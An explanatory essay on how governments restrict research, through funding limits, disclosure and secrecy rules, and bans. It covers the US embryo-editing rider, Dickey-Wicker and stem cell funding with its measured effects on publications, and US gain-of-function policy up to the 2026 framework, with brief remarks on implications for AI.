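# How governments restrict advanced technology research: funding limits, disclosure rules and bans, and what they suggest for AI

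## Three instruments and how they differ

Governments have three main instruments for restricting scientific research, and the choice among them determines which researchers have to stop. They can refuse to fund the work, regulate information about it, or ban it. Information rules either require researchers to report what they do or forbid them to publish what they find. Governments have used these instruments on embryo research, dangerous pathogens, nuclear physics, cryptography, genetic engineering and schemes to cool the climate, and a legislature could use the same ones to restrict research on artificial intelligence (AI).

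A funding limit denies public money to a kind of research while leaving the research itself legal. One American example is cloning by nuclear transfer, in which a scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. No federal law forbids this, according to *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*, a document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a moratorium dating from 2002 keeps federal research money away from it. Scientists who depend on federal grants therefore have to stop or find other money, such as a private donor's. Congress often writes funding limits as appropriations riders, which are conditions attached to a yearly spending law that say what agencies may not do with the money.

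Disclosure rules can either require researchers to share their work or forbid them to. A disclosure requirement makes researchers or firms report their work to a regulator or the public. Sponsors of many American clinical trials, for instance, must post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the FDA contacted more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. It adds that this doesn't show whether companies hid the results or just lost track of the paperwork. A secrecy rule forbids researchers to publish or share certain results. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, made information about the design of atomic weapons secret until the government chose to release it. Neither kind of rule stops an experiment, but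 scientists have much less reason to run one if they can never publish the results.

A ban makes the research illegal, whoever pays for it, and sets a penalty for violations. Germany's 1990 ban on genetic research on human embryos, for example, also applies to privately funded work.

### Incidental and substantive restrictions

Legal scholars also sort research rules by what they restrict. An incidental restriction limits where, when or how scientists work. Examples include laboratory safety codes, consent forms for human subjects and standards for animal care, and a scientist who complies with them may study any question. A substantive restriction limits which research may go ahead because of the knowledge it yields. Moral prohibitions fit that definition a little awkwardly, since people who object to embryo research mostly object to what happens to the embryo, not to the knowledge gained.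 But a moral prohibition still counts as substantive if no way of doing the work would satisfy it, because it then closes a whole line of inquiry.

Democracies have adopted many incidental rules over the decades but few substantive ones. The usual comparison is with free speech, where American law lets a city decide when and where a march takes place but gives it far less control over the marchers' message. Governments similarly regulated inventions when they reached the market but let scientists choose their research questions, on the theory that scientists judge research better than legislators do and that nobody can foresee what basic research will find. President Reagan adopted this principle in a 1985 directive, which held that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". How far the US Constitution protects research is unsettled. Another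 reason democracies have favored incidental rules is that these rules deal with visible harms, such as a burned technician or an injured patient, whereas the harm from a piece of knowledge usually has to be predicted.

Two concerns have weakened this consensus. The first is dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, and which in biology needs far less equipment than nuclear physics did. The second is moral objection to the work itself. People who disagree about a dual-use experiment generally agree on which uses are good and which are bad, but not on how likely each is. Disputes over embryo research are about whether the work is wrong, so better evidence on risk will not settle them.

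The long-standing reluctance to restrict research because of its content applies most strongly to bans. Funding limits on cloning and secrecy rules on bomb design also single out research by its content, but they are easier to defend. Refusing to fund research looks like a budget decision, and a rule against publishing lets the work continue.

### Licences, moratoria, export controls and voluntary restraint

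Several other measures are easily confused with these instruments. A licence, for example, allows research under certain conditions, and the researcher has to apply for it. Licensing differs from a ban only if the regulator is allowed to approve some applications.

A moratorium is a ban or funding stop meant to be temporary, ending on a date or when some condition is met. The word describes only how long the restriction is intended to last, and that intention is weak evidence of how long it will last. The FDA document on cloning still called the 2002 funding stop a moratorium at least twelve years later.

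Export controls govern what crosses a border, whether goods, software or technical data. A laboratory can do the research at home and still need a permit to send the product abroad. For a scientist who publishes openly, a rule against sending a paper or a piece of code to foreigners also works as a secrecy rule.

Scientists also hold back voluntarily. Some journals and scientific societies have policies for withholding details of dangerous results, and researchers drop topics because they fear their colleagues' disapproval or a campaign by activists. This restraint can be effective, but a determined dissenter can ignore it without legal penalty.

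### Four features of any restriction

To see how a rule affects a working scientist, it helps to know what it restricts, whom it covers, how long it lasts, and what happens to someone who breaks it. A name like "ban" or "moratorium" reveals fairly little about that effect. The examples above compare as follows.

| Restriction | Target | Whom it reaches | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
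| US funding limit on cloning by nuclear transfer | Research using the technique | Scientists who want federal money | A moratorium dating from 2002 | No grant |
| US duty to post trial results | Results of covered clinical trials | Public and private sponsors | Permanent | Fines, loss of federal grant money |
| US secrecy rule on atomic weapons | Information about weapon design | Anyone who holds the information | Until the government releases it | Prison |
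| German embryo ban | Genetic research on human embryos | Everyone working in Germany | Until parliament changes the law | Prison or a fine |

The column on reach matters most for AI, and for any other field where private firms do much of the work, because a funding limit doesn't affect companies that don't seek government grants.

### A hard case: the embryo-editing rider

One American law seems not to fit this scheme. Since the 2016 budget, the law that funds the FDA has included a rider on heritable embryo editing, meaning changes to an embryo's genes that the resulting child could pass on. President Obama signed the first version on 18 December 2015. It was due to expire with the fiscal year unless Congress renewed it, as Cohen and Adashi (2016) pointed out at the time in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*.

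Understanding the rider requires knowing the ordinary procedure for drug trials. Anyone in the United States who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first request an exemption from the FDA by filing an investigational new drug application. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, so a trial cannot begin if the application is never received.

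The rider's text is odder than the bar on reviewing such trials that accounts usually describe. It appears as section 734 of the 2026 funding act for the FDA (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its first sentence forbids the agency to spend money on telling a sponsor that an application has arrived, if the research involves intentionally creating or modifying a human embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". The second sentence doesn't restrict spending. It treats any such application as never received and adds that the exemption "may not go into effect". Without it, a sponsor might have argued that the trial could begin because the agency had not responded within 30 days.

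So the rider is written as a funding limit on a regulator but works as a ban on everybody else. A second rider has a weaker effect because it restricts a funder instead. It stops the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, from paying for the editing of sperm, eggs or embryos. Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019) noted that anyone with private funding can still do such work. The first rider leaves no such alternative, because nobody else can grant the FDA's permission. The FDA itself treated that rider as a ban in 2017, when it considered mitochondrial replacement, a technique that puts a mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg so that her child escapes an inherited disease. Its advisory said that clinical research with the technique "cannot legally proceed in the United States", as reported by RAPS (2017), a professional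 society for regulatory specialists.

The rider targets clinical use: a laboratory that edits embryos but never transfers one to a womb has no drug trial to register. It applies to private firms and clinics as well as universities, and it lasts one fiscal year at a time. The rider itself carries no penalty for researchers, but anyone who goes ahead without the exemption breaks the ordinary drug laws, which do carry penalties. It is therefore a ban that expires yearly, even though it is part of a spending law. *Gene Editing Sperm and Eggs (not Embryos)* (Cohen, Sherkow and Adashi, 2020) calls it the main statute against clinical use of heritable editing, even though its spending clause stops only two clerical acts.

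The same lawyers think the rider has a gap. It refers to a human embryo, and no embryo exists until sperm meets egg. They argue that a scientist who edits sperm or eggs beforehand does not modify an embryo, any more than a couple does by choosing a donor. To support this, they imagine a person born from an edited embryo who wants children. If using edited sperm or eggs triggers the rider, that person would seem to need an FDA application to reproduce, and the FDA could not acknowledge it.

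Macintosh (2021), in *Gene Editing Sperm and Eggs for Use in Clinical Trials*, replied that this reading ignores the word "created". Congress wrote "created or modified", so creating an embryo that contains a heritable change must count as well as altering one that already exists. Researchers have added a gene for a fluorescent protein to cat eggs, fertilized them, and produced kittens that glow green and pass the trait on. Macintosh argues that anyone who did this with human eggs would be intentionally creating embryos with a heritable modification. Cohen and his co-authors answered that the change must still happen after fertilization. Macintosh's reading fits the wording better, and the FDA's practice supports it. The full title of the agency's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* also mentions donor mitochondria placed in "reproductive cells".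 A court could still disagree with the agency. The uncertainty in this two-sentence provision comes from what Congress chose to target.

The rider is still in force as of 5 December 2026, under a stopgap that funds the FDA until 11 December. Congress passed the stopgap before the 2026 funding act ran out on 30 September, and it is now Public Law 119-103, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Its text, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, continues FDA funding under the previous year's "authority and conditions". Those conditions include the rider, section 734, so it carried over without being restated. Newberger and colleagues report that the House also kept the rider, under the same section number, in the full-year bill for 2027 that it passed in June.

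### Political plausibility

Political plausibility is the chance that a government with the power to adopt a restriction does so and keeps it in force long enough to matter, which depends on the restriction's purpose. A pause to let officials write safety rules has done its job once the rules exist, while a moral prohibition that lapses after two years has mostly failed. Whether a restriction achieves its aim is a separate question from whether it is adopted and lasts. Legislatures often pass laws that people can evade, but people arguing about research policy often confuse these questions, for example when they claim that a ban could never pass because scientists would evade it.

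The embryo rider shows how widely the answers can differ. It was easy to adopt. Cohen et al. say it entered the 2015 spending bill surreptitiously and with little discussion. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, sponsored it. The people with the most to lose, would-be parents who carry serious genetic diseases, were few and scattered.

The rider has lasted nearly eleven years, although it expires every year unless Congress renews it. The yearly deadline has protected it, because Congress has to fund the FDA, each new bill starts from the old text, and a stopgap renews every condition at once. The one serious attempt to remove it came in May 2019, when a House spending panel under Democratic control left the rider out of its draft. The full committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June, according to Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing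 Review at FDA*. A few months earlier, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Scientific American quoted Aderholt as warning of "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Opponents of the rider answered that dropping it would merely let the FDA review these applications like any others. Macintosh argues that the rider survives because it lets Congress avoid debating heritable editing at all.

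Whether it works is much less clear. People usually cite the case of John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, against it. In a letter to Zhang, FDA (2017) wrote that his firm had used mitochondrial replacement to make an embryo in the United States and then exported it to Mexico for implantation. The mother gave birth to a healthy boy, according to Bangor Daily News' *FDA cracks down on company marketing three parent babies* (2017). But the birth was in April 2016, so the transfer must have come before Congress adopted the rider in December 2015. The episode shows that a clinic can get round the FDA by crossing a border, with or without the rider. Zhang's later conduct is better evidence. That April he asked the FDA for a meeting about a clinical trial, when the agency could no longer accept an application, and he agreed to make no more such embryos in the United States.

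The rider also hasn't ended private interest in the field. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is testing ways to repair disease genes in human embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company can legally do this work in the laboratory but can't run a clinical trial.

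## Withholding public money: embryo research in the United States

The embryo-editing rider reaches private clinics because it stops a regulator from acting. An older rider, on research with human embryos, restricts only what agencies can fund, so it shows more clearly what withholding public money can and can't stop. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after the Republican congressmen Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, became law in January 1996 in a spending act that covered the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It forbids the agencies funded by that act to pay for creating human embryos for research. They also can't fund "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", or knowingly put at more risk than federal rules allow for a fetus in the womb.

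Like the embryo-editing rider, Dickey-Wicker expires with each year's spending act. Congress has renewed it every year since 1996, including years when Democrats controlled both chambers.

Federal money for embryo research was scarce long before the rider. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) dates the first restrictions to 1973. In 1993, a Democratic Congress cleared the way for NIH to fund embryo research, and President Clinton accepted part of this but refused to pay for creating embryos solely for research. The Republican majority elected in 1994 then used the rider to block the rest. The rider also ended the chance of federal support for research on in vitro fertilization, because the procedure usually creates more embryos than patients use.

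### The stem cell rule of 2001

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Isolating them destroys an embryo a few days old, but the cells then keep dividing, and laboratories can share the resulting population, called a line, for years. Geron, a biotechnology company, funded Thomson's work.

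This raised the question of whether the government could pay for research on a line if somebody else had paid to derive it. Harriet Rabb, the top lawyer at the federal health department, concluded in January 1999 that it could, because the cells are not embryos. NIH issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited proposals, but President Bush took office before NIH had awarded any grants, and he put the proposals on hold.

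On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a narrower rule. NIH could fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that existed that day but not on any derived later. State, local and private money remained free of federal conditions. For the existing lines, Bush said, "the life and death decision has already been made", so funding research on them would give nobody a reason to destroy another embryo. The White House counted more than 60 eligible lines. Only about 20 ever became available, and the mouse cells used to grow the lines had contaminated most of the eligible ones, making them poorly suited to treatments.

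The rule produced the first federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research, though people often remember it as a cut. By 2005 these grants came to about $24 million a year, out of some $550 million for stem cells of all kinds. However, scientists lost the broader program they had expected since 2000.

### Why a funding limit was the available compromise

The rule dismayed opponents of embryo research because the government would pay for some work that depended on destroyed embryos, while supporters predicted that the limits would slow medicine down. Still, each side got something it cared about. People who believe that destroying an embryo is wrong may want to stop it and also to avoid paying for it through their taxes. A funding limit spares them from paying without needing a majority for a ban. That majority did not exist, since Congress could not even agree to ban human cloning.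 Supporters kept the right to do the research with money from other sources.

Denying grants for research that destroys embryos, while leaving companies free to do it, was a compromise between people who disagreed about whether destroying an embryo is killing. Critics can object that it makes little moral sense, because companies should not be free to do the research if it involves killing, and the case for denying grants is weak if it doesn't. But the policy only had to be acceptable to both sides, and it needed no new law, because the president could set the funding rule alone.

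This made the 2001 rule easy to adopt and later to remove. In 2006 and 2007 Congress passed bills to widen the funding, and Bush vetoed both. On 9 March 2009 President Obama revoked the rule by executive order. New NIH guidelines that July allowed grants for research on later lines, provided the lines came from embryos that patients had donated after fertility treatment. But Obama could not revoke Dickey-Wicker, so federal money still could not pay for deriving a line.

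Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued. They argued that studying a line is part of the same research as deriving it, so the rider forbade funding for both, and that the new policy forced them to compete for grants with embryonic stem cell researchers. In August 2010 Royce Lamberth, a federal judge in Washington, ordered NIH to stop the funding. His reading of the rider would have ruled out even the grants that Bush allowed. An appeals court allowed funding to resume within weeks and overturned the order in April 2011, by two votes to one. The majority found the rider's wording ambiguous and Rabb's narrow reading, which NIH followed, reasonable. In support, they pointed out that Congress had renewed the same words every year while knowing that NIH funded such research. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013.

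### Separate laboratories and state money

Between 2001 and 2009, a scientist with a federal grant could still study a new stem cell line, but not with anything the grant had paid for. Anyone who took both federal and other money had to keep two physically and organizationally separate laboratories, with duplicate rooms and equipment and separate accounts. Much of this cost was fixed, so it was hardest on small laboratories and on universities without rich donors. Harvard could afford it because its Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, and several professors ran a second laboratory. Furman and colleagues found no precise national figure for private funding but thought it roughly matched public funding.

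The states were free to ban the research or fund it themselves. Louisiana banned research that used or destroyed embryos, while eight states, including Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois, authorized money for stem cell research or buildings.

California went furthest. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research over about ten years and gave priority to work the federal government was unlikely to fund. That averages $300 million a year, more than twelve times what federal agencies spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, though the California money also covered other kinds of stem cell. Burgin (2016), in *Human embryonic stem cell research and Proposition 71*, calls it the most expansive state-funded medical research initiative in American history. Burgin acknowledges flaws in the program and pitfalls in leaving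 such a field to the states, but concludes that the country benefited from the program given federal policy at the time.

State money was slow to arrive. New Jersey, the first state to award research grants, did so only in December 2005, and lawsuits held up California's bonds until 2007.

### What the 2001 rule did to American research

Measuring the rule's effect requires an estimate of how much Americans would have published without it. The field was new and growing everywhere, so comparing American publications before and after the rule would not isolate its effect. Furman and colleagues therefore compared the field with research on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes, which faced no special funding rule. Both fields began to grow rapidly in the United States in 1998, and scientists thought them similarly important. Few laboratories could easily switch between them.

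The economists took 16 founding articles on human embryonic stem cells, drawn from an NIH report, and 51 on RNAi. They counted the papers that cited these articles each year from 1996 to 2007, treating a citation as a sign that the later paper built on the earlier one, and sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how American citations to the stem cell articles changed relative to foreign ones, then adjusted for the same change in RNAi, which reflects the general spread of science to other countries.

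By this measure, American research on embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after 2001, though the estimated shortfall varied from year to year.

| Year | US follow-on research, as a share of the expected level |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 64% |
| 2000 | 89% |
| 2001 | 49% |
| 2002 | 43% |
| 2003 | 40% |
| 2004 | 67% |
| 2005 | 74% |
| 2006 | 66% |
| 2007 | 79% |

The 2007 figure is statistically indistinguishable from full recovery, but it is imprecise. Its 95 percent range runs from about half the expected level to a fifth above that level.

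The 25 leading American universities lost about 33 percent on average and almost fully recovered after 2003, whereas other American institutions lost about 46 percent and recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then returned to the expected level, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. The rule therefore hindered most the scientists who had neither a wealthy employer nor a partner abroad.

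A worked example gives a sense of scale. Furman and colleagues list 1,604 American papers from 2002 onwards that cited the stem cell articles. Their estimate for 2002 to 2007 is that American output ran at 0.589 of the expected level. Dividing the first number by the second gives the papers expected without the shock:

1,604 ÷ 0.589 ≈ 2,723 papers expected

2,723 − 1,604 ≈ 1,119 papers lost, or 41 percent

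The rounder estimate of 35 to 40 percent gives a loss of about 860 to 1,070 papers. All of these figures are rough, partly because a paper that cited several of the 16 articles was probably counted more than once. The loss is also only to the United States, and some of the work may have been done elsewhere.

It is harder to say how much of this loss the August 2001 rule caused. Projects in this field took about six months to a year to reach print, so the rule can hardly explain the drop in 2001 itself. The economists attribute that drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and they concede that uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have discouraged research in the following years too. The low figure for 1999, before Bush was a general-election candidate, could be chance, but it shows how noisy the yearly estimates are.

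The result also depends on the comparison field. When the economists replaced RNAi with other stem cell research, which used adult or animal cells, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003 and was gone in 2004 to 2007. They distrust this comparison because scientists could move between the two kinds of work. But if Americans had moved from embryonic to adult cells, the gap between the fields should have looked bigger. The shortfall more likely disappeared because many laboratories used both kinds of cell, so that problems in one field also affected the other, or because American stem cell research was falling behind for reasons unrelated to the rule.

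### Where the research moved

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted publications instead of citations and found no significant effect on American output. Of 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, 34 percent had American authors, compared with 29 percent of papers on other stem cell research and 34 percent of those on RNAi over the same years.

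The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues do report an early American lag, but only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's, so those years have little effect on a total that runs to 2010. The citation study covers a broader group of scientists, since they could cite Thomson without working on human embryonic cells. Equal American shares in the two fields would show that nothing was lost only if Americans would otherwise have done equally well in both.

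Vakili and colleagues are more persuasive on geography. Publication trends were parallel across different groups of American states until about 2007, when output began to rise steeply in the states that had funded the research early and fall in those that never had. California alone accounted for 30 percent. The timing suggests that state money made a difference, although some of it surely went to places that already had strong laboratories. Nearly 30 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author, disproportionately from countries with flexible laws, such as Canada, Britain and Israel. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given them an opening.

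The rule most affected the work it targeted, the derivation of new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho, in a 2014 study that Vakili and colleagues discuss, found that this work lagged behind other embryonic stem cell research in the United States. Derivation made up less than a tenth of the field, so the loss barely shows in the total. Countries that restricted the research itself, by law or through strong social norms, fell much further behind. Ten of them, including Germany and Italy, produced 28 percent of other stem cell papers but only 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells.

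### Effects on companies

The rule left private research legal, but companies also draw on publicly funded science. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, looked for an indirect effect on firms developing cell therapies, which are treatments made of living cells. In 2002 American companies moved 26 new therapies into clinical or preclinical trials, and foreign companies moved five. By 2005 the American number had fallen to ten and the foreign number had risen to 24. American firms regained the lead in 2006. American universities' share of commercial deals in the field also fell, from about 16 percent in 1998–2000 to 10 percent in 2001–2003, before recovering.

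Projects that American firms started in 2001–2003 also failed more often than foreign ones, 92 percent of the time against 85 percent. Before 2001, the rates had been 76 percent for American projects and 79 percent for foreign ones. A project counted as a failure if the company dropped it and found nobody to license it.

This evidence of harm to industry is suggestive but weak. The failure rates for 2001–2003 are based on 52 American projects and 27 foreign ones, so the seven-point gap amounts to about four American projects. More than a third of the American therapies across the whole sample used the patient's own cells, which cannot have come from an embryo. Huang and Jong take the wider slump as a sign that the damage spread beyond the restricted field, but any other problem affecting small American biotechnology firms in those years could have caused the same slump. They also found no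 lasting effect on firms' ability to complete projects.

All three studies describe an early setback followed by recovery, and the two on publications agree that scientists got round the rule by working with foreign partners. The academic recovery began in 2004, before any state had awarded a grant, so state money cannot have started it. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely to have started it, with state money sustaining it later. None of the studies can show whether patients lost a treatment, because there is no record of therapies that nobody developed. The studies also don't count the embryos that researchers destroyed, although opponents of the research cared most about that destruction. The funding limit kept federal money out of it, but whether the limit saved any embryos is unknown.

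### What remains in force in 2026

Dickey-Wicker is now almost 31 years old. *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) lists it as section 508 of both the House and the Senate spending bills for 2026. The guide comes from the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy arm, which supports the rider. The stopgap that funds the government until 11 December 2026 extends the 2026 conditions to NIH as well as the FDA. California voters renewed the state program in 2020 with another $5.5 billion in bonds.

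In a notice of 23 January 2026, NIH (2026) stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for federal funding while it reviews whether scientists still need them. Researchers can keep using the 503 lines it has already approved. Bush's rule also limited funding to existing lines, but the NIH pause leaves scientists far more of them. It also has a technical justification that Bush lacked, because scientists can now turn ordinary adult cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. NIH's support for work on these cells is growing, while its support for embryonic cell research has been flat since 2019. Before the pause, the agency had last approved a new embryonic line in December 2023. Also in January 2026, NIH ended its support for research with human fetal tissue, again citing alternatives.

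The old dispute resurfaced in the public comments. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, urged the agency in its *Public Comment* (2026) to stop paying for the work because many Americans object to it on moral grounds. The ISSCR, the international society for stem cell research, called continued federal investment essential. A federation of American biology societies asked NIH to lift the pause (Randolph 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Comments closed on 24 April, and NIH has announced no decision since. NIH can lift the pause without asking Congress because it is an agency policy, but it could pay to derive new lines only if Congress dropped or changed the rider.

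## Withholding public money: dangerous pathogen research

The dispute over gain-of-function research, unlike the one over embryo research, is mostly about risks and benefits. These experiments give a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties. Supporters argue that viruses mutate constantly, and that scientists who know which mutations would let a bird flu spread among people can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Opponents answer that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic, and that scientists could learn much the same things through safer methods, such as computer modeling. Neither side can settle the argument with accident figures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for Congress, no single body collects reports of laboratory incidents, and some reports never leave the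 institution where the incident happened.

Since 2014 the federal government has issued five successive policies on this research, all of them relying mainly on its control of grants.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 review framework

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Officials had worried about such work since 2011, when two NIH-funded projects on the airborne spread of H5N1 bird flu set off a dispute over whether to publish the results. But the immediate trigger was a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, unrelated to gain-of-function experiments. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites these lapses as background to the decision. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports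 that the government also asked scientists already doing the work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects and contracts that it thought the pause covered. The pause was meant to last while officials weighed the risks and benefits of such research and worked out how to review it. The White House science office published guidance for a review system in January 2017, and the federal health department, which includes NIH, adopted one that December. The pause lasted just over three years.

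Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed a project before funding it if the work was likely to create, transfer or use a pathogen that scientists had enhanced and that could cause a pandemic. No other department set up such a review. The number of projects affected is hard to determine. The health department meant to publish information on the ones it approved, but the website is no longer active, and the department never released figures on proposals that scientists withdrew after referral. Defenders of the system argued that the small number of reported projects showed that existing rules were enough, but it could equally mean that the definition missed projects that needed review.

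In an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, researchers gave a bat coronavirus called WIV1 spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight other coronaviruses. The altered virus could infect human cells. Critics said the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and the 2017 framework should have sent it for review. Others, reportedly including NIH, replied that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it. They disagreed about the baseline, since an experiment can create a new virus without making it measurably worse than the original.

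### The 2024 policy and the 2025 executive order

The COVID-19 pandemic made this technical dispute political. Concern about the pandemic and the Wuhan studies prompted the White House to issue a broader policy in May 2024, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces a report from Science. The policy merged the rules for gain-of-function work with those for dual-use research and required special review for more studies. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

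It never did. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies were to suspend funding for such research at least until the new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the order also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

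NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, and on 18 June it announced that it would terminate or suspend existing projects (*Implementation Update*, 2025). By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB), HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 awards for TB research among them. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

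The replacement policy was due in early September 2025. The government released it on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late, and the suspension continued in the meantime.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment has to meet two tests to count. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

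1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. weakening a beneficial immune response to the agent, or a vaccine's protection against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful medical or agricultural treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
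7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Without this test the list would cover much ordinary microbiology, because scientists routinely change which cells a harmless virus can infect. The policy defines these consequences as a substantially negative effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The effect can also be an information hazard, meaning harm from what the research reveals. Insofar as it covers such hazards, the policy is a substantive restriction in the strict sense.

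Earlier dual-use rules depended on lists of agents, but the 2026 policy applies to any agent that can cause disease or other harm. Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs.

Another footnote extends the first outcome to the creation of mirror organisms. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but natural life uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would be a microbe engineered from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so in theory it could threaten all life on Earth. Scientists disagree about whether to prohibit the work this early, and no government has passed a law against it, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*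 (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. The footnote fits poorly in its place in the list, because building a mirror microbe from scratch doesn't enhance an existing agent. Still, it shows that a government can withdraw funding from a line of research before anyone has completed it, when few careers or companies depend on the work.

### Independent review and countries of concern

Research that might meet the definition falls into a separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review. Every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether the proposal belongs in either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a full assessment and a plan for changing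 the experiment so that it never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research.

These documents go to a new independent review body that serves all the funding agencies. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a national security need. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work was not risky. If a funded experiment unexpectedly starts to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

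The rules on foreign research are simpler and in one respect much broader, because they also cover experiments that are not dangerous. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern, so even a study of crop genetics would be ineligible. Risky research in other countries is eligible only if the agency finds local oversight adequate. Under these rules, the United States could not fund the Wuhan experiments today, whether or not they enhanced a virus.

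Purely computational work is largely exempt. Scientists may use federal money to develop software that models pathogens, or to design new ones on a computer, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions apply when a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in biology through an interagency group instead of denying it funds. The exemption protects a large and mostly harmless field, but it also lets publicly funded researchers produce a dangerous design that somebody else could build.

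### Testing the definition on tuberculosis research

The suspended TB projects show how much depends on the second test. NIH flagged twelve of them under the executive order's clause on resistance to treatment, which the 2026 policy repeats almost word for word as its third outcome. Most of the suspended studies look for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. A common way to confirm that a mutation causes resistance is to put it into a strain that lacks it and see whether the drug still works. That experiment makes an agent resistant to a useful treatment, even if the same mutation is already widespread in patients.

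Whether the government may fund research that makes TB drug-resistant therefore depends on the possible consequences. Scientists don't usually expect TB to cause an explosive outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can cure it. Antibiotics offer less reassurance when researchers have made a strain resistant, although other drugs may still work. A sensible reviewer would probably approve most of these studies after asking which drugs still work and whether the mutation is already common. But the policy sets no threshold for these judgments, so a cautious reviewer could refuse the same studies without misreading it.

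Other suspended projects should be easier to classify. Treatment Action Group says that some of the TB studies aimed to weaken the bacterium, which is not one of the seven outcomes. NIH also halted studies of the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses, although the scientists were not working directly with a pathogen. The 2026 definition covers only research "with a biological agent", which on a natural reading excludes these antibody studies.

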